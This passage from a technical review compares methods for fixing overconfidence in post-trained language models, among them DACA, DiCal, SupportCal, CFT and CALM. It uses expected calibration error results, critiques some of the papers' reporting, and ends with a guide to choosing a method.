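The paper includes a proof that the best temperature for a question is infinite whenever the pretrained model gives the post-trained model's answer a probability below 1/k, where k is the number of options. This isn't always true with more than two options. Luo, Lin and colleagues derive the exact condition, which is that the temperature is finite if the average of the post-trained logits, weighted by the pretrained probabilities, exceeds their plain average. For example, if the post-trained logits are 10, 9, 0 and 0 and the pretrained probabilities are 20%, 70%, 5% and 5%, the weighted average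 is 8.3 and the plain average is 4.75. The best temperature is therefore finite, even though the pretrained model gives the post-trained model's answer a probability of only 20%, below the 1/4 threshold. Some disagreements between the two models are thus less harmful than the 2025 proof implies.

DACA still works well. With a separate temperature for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, it cut the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 23.7% to 8.6%, while temperature scaling with labels cut it to 9.7%. DACA did better than the labelled method on three of four models, probably because each subject had few labelled questions. The pretrained model doesn't have to be from the same developer. GPT-4o's ECE fell to 7.0% with the pretrained Gemma 3 12B, and to 7.8% and 8.0% with two other small open models.

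However, dropping disagreements discards a lot of data. Across the models that Luo, Lin and colleagues examined, the median disagreement rate was 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on the maths questions. When they gradually added the disagreements back, calibration was best with roughly half of them included and got worse as the share approached 100%.

DiCal, which Luo, Wang and colleagues first published under the name Dual-Align, keeps every question but treats disagreements differently. It works in four steps:

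1. The program converts the internal state after each layer into probabilities for the options, in both models.
2. It finds the layer at which the difference between the two models jumps most. On questions where they agree, the difference stays small throughout. On disagreements, it rises sharply at some middle layer.
3. From that layer on, it measures how evenly the model's support for its answer is spread across the layers. The measure is an entropy, which is low when a few layers dominate.
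4. It chooses one temperature for all questions. Where the jump is small, the temperature mainly has to match the final probabilities of the two models. Where the jump is large, it mainly has to match their entropies.

The table shows ECE on MMLU.

| Model | No correction | DACA | DiCal | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 7.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.7% | 5.1% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
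| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8% | 16.8% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

DiCal came close to the labelled method on all three models, but the explanation for its success is less convincing. The researchers interpret low entropy as a sign that a model commits early and then holds the same confidence from layer to layer, but equal support at every layer would give the highest entropy. The paper also contains a reporting error, as a second table gives Qwen2.5 14B an uncorrected ECE of 23.8%, which is Gemma's figure in the main results. DiCal needs access to a model's layers, so outsiders can't use it to correct a model such as GPT-4o.

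SupportCal instead gives each disagreement a weight. It divides the pretrained model's probability for the post-trained model's answer by its probability for its own most likely answer, then multiplies the result by the average of the same ratio in other pretrained models. Suppose the post-trained model answers A, and the pretrained model gives B 45% and A 40%. The ratio is 0.89, and if the average in the other models is 0.8, the question counts as 0.71 of an agreement. If the pretrained model gives B 85% and A 5%, the question counts for very little.

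SupportCal reduced average ECE from DACA's 6.7% to 5.1% on MedMCQA and from 7.8% to 5.7% on maths. The improvement is consistent but small compared with DACA's, which reduced ECE from 31.9% to 6.7% on MedMCQA and from 26.4% to 7.8% on maths. SupportCal still had an ECE of about 15% on a test of sentiment in tweets. Luo, Lin and colleagues didn't compare it with DiCal.

Developers without a pretrained model can try CAPE, which asks each question several times, changing the order of the options each time, and combines the probabilities. In the same tests, its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 18.0% on MedMCQA and 7.5% on maths, where it beat SupportCal on three of seven models. Combining the probabilities can change the chosen answer, so developers need to measure accuracy separately.

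### Fine-tuning for calibration

Xiao and colleagues adjust the model's weights to restore calibration. They attribute the miscalibration to preference collapse, in which a model favours the preferred answer more strongly than raters do. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is correct.

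Their theory sets a threshold at the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero. A model below this threshold is in the calibratable regime, where fine-tuning can in principle remove the calibration error without reducing accuracy. A model above it is in the non-calibratable regime and must have some calibration error, because by definition no model that accurate has an ECE of zero.

The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows where the threshold lies for a real model. The threshold also can't be a hard limit on ECE, because any model can reach zero ECE without changing its answers if it gives its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. The two regimes are more useful as a description of the experiments, where gentle fine-tuning improved calibration and heavier fine-tuning raised accuracy but left more calibration error.

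The gentle version, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the model for five passes on 3,000 exam questions, minimizing the log loss on the letter of the right answer. The reported version has no calibration term, because adding one made little difference, so it is ordinary supervised fine-tuning at a low learning rate. It can still improve calibration because the log loss is a proper scoring rule.

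The heavier version, RCFT, also trains the model to predict the text of the questions, and adds a calibration term. It repeats these steps on each pass:

1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's confidence in its top option.
2. Compute the accuracy in each bin.
3. Set a target for each question, in which the top option gets the bin's accuracy and the others share the rest in their existing order.
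4. Train the model on the log loss plus λ times the squared difference between its probabilities and the target.

The table shows results on 2,000 other questions from the same datasets.

| Model | ECE before | ECE, CFT | ECE, RCFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CFT | Accuracy, RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 19.5% | 2.4% | 9.0% | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% |
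| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6% | 5.4% | 9.9% | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1% | 6.5% | 9.8% | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% |

Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51% and raised accuracy in every model. Temperature scaling lowered ECE to 6.0–11.3% on the same questions. On school science questions from a dataset not used in training, CFT lowered ECE to 2.3–6.9% and again raised accuracy.

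RCFT's gains in accuracy are harder to interpret. A rise of 17 to 23 points from training on 3,000 questions is very large, and RCFT was no more accurate than CFT overall on the science questions. The models may have learned something specific to these datasets.

The calibration term in RCFT also did little to improve calibration. With λ = 0, Llama had an accuracy of 89.6% and an ECE of 8.8%. With λ = 1, its accuracy was 83.4% and its ECE was 9.0%. OLMo and Mistral showed the same pattern. Only Vicuna became better calibrated. Its ECE fell from 12.2% to 4.7%, but its accuracy fell by 23 points. Training on the calibration term alone produced an almost perfect ECE but an accuracy of about 25%, the same as random guessing.

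Preference ratings hardly changed on average. A GPT-4 judge compared each CFT model's answers with the original's and preferred CFT for Llama (51.7%) and OLMo (62.5%), but not for Vicuna (46.5%) or Mistral (47.0%). Scores on two standard chat benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. These results are reassuring, but the researchers set no margin for an acceptable loss, so they don't establish that the ratings are equivalent.

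CFT's success may depend heavily on its settings. Jin and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later ran CFT on the same four models and the same kinds of questions. ECE was near 24% for all four, worse than with no correction for every model except Mistral. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, 20 times the original, with a larger batch and a small calibration term. Five passes at that rate may have led the models to memorise the training questions. One safeguard is to measure ECE after each pass on questions not used in training, and to stop when it begins to rise.

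### The 2026 bilevel method

Jin and colleagues proposed CALM, which tries to build into the model a correction that holds across subjects. Each token in the vocabulary gets its own scale and shift, whereas temperature scaling uses one number for all tokens. Training has two levels. The lower level trains the model on the usual log loss. The upper level adjusts the scales and shifts to make predictions on held-out inputs more spread out, but only while the model stays close to the lowest training loss it could reach. CALM estimates that loss by training a copy of the model for 20 extra steps.

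Spreading out the predictions helps an overconfident model, but the objective has no accuracy term to limit the spreading. The researchers chose the learning rates that gave the lowest ECE among settings that kept more than 80% of the original accuracy. The ECE figures they list for the chosen settings are identical to their main results, which suggests that they used the same questions for choosing and testing.

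The table shows results on exam questions after training on Alpaca.

| Model | ECE before | ECE, CALM | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 17.8% | 10.5% | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.8% | 3.8% | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.2% | 8.8% | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 8.2% | 59.8% | 51.6% |

CALM lowered ECE in all four models, but Mistral lost eight points of accuracy, and Llama lost 5.8 points on average across five other benchmarks. ECE also varied across three runs, averaging 14.9% with a standard deviation of 12.1 points for Mistral and 11.0% with a standard deviation of 8.5 points for Llama.

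CALM is worth considering only when no labelled questions resemble the ones the model will answer. When the researchers trained and tested on exam questions, temperature scaling gave every model a lower ECE (2.2–5.9%, against 3.8–25.3% for CALM). Temperature scaling took less than a minute, while CALM took about two hours.

### Multiple choice and free text

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. In free text, a model can word the same answer in many ways, and training it to be less certain of option "A" doesn't necessarily change how often it writes "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia.

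Jin and colleagues also tested free-text answers to 300 trivia questions, measuring confidence by how often 20 sampled answers agreed in meaning. In these four models, calibration on multiple-choice exam questions was a poor guide to calibration on free text. Before any correction, Mistral had the worst ECE on exam questions (33.5%) but only 7.4% on free text, while Vicuna had the best on exam questions (5.8%) and the worst on free text (14.2%).

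The repairs didn't carry over reliably either. Training with CFT on a different set of free-text questions raised the average ECE from 8.5% to 11.1%, even with the calibration weight tuned for each model. CALM lowered it to 6.7%. With only 300 questions, a difference of one or two points could be chance.

DACA and DiCal handle free text by having the model write an answer and then judge whether it is correct. The temperature adjusts the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in that judgment. On TruthfulQA, DACA cut the ECE of Qwen2.5 32B from 31.0% to 5.2% this way. The method is practical for deciding whether to show an answer to a user, but it leaves the distribution of the answers themselves as sharp as before.

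### Choosing a repair

| What the developer has | What to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Stated confidence, averaged over several replies | Several prompts, on a small labelled set |
| Probabilities and labelled questions | Temperature scaling | ECE in each subject separately |
| Probabilities and a pretrained model, no labels | DACA, or SupportCal if several pretrained models are available | How often the models disagree |
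| Access to the layers of both models, no labels | DiCal | The answers to a small labelled sample |
| Weights and labelled questions | Temperature scaling, then CFT if it isn't enough | Accuracy, chat quality and free-text calibration |

When labelled questions are available, temperature scaling is the best starting point, because it takes little compute, is easy to reverse and can't lower accuracy as long as the model still generates its answers the same way. Fine-tuning is harder to justify unless AUROC is also poor. In that case the model needs better information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and temperature scaling can't provide that. The papers on CFT and CALM don't report AUROC, so a developer would have to measure whether either method improves it.

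Correcting a model's probabilities does not by itself remove hedges from its wording. Temperature scaling changes a number computed alongside the answer, so "Canberra, though views differ" reads the same whether the corrected confidence is 60% or 99%. CFT trains the model to produce an answer letter, and nobody has reported whether it changes the amount of hedging in longer answers. A developer could use the corrected confidence to decide which answers to reword, for example by removing an empty hedge when answers at that confidence are right 95% of the time. This separate edit would have to leave factual caveats alone, and the developer would then need to remeasure the hedging rates on right and wrong answers.
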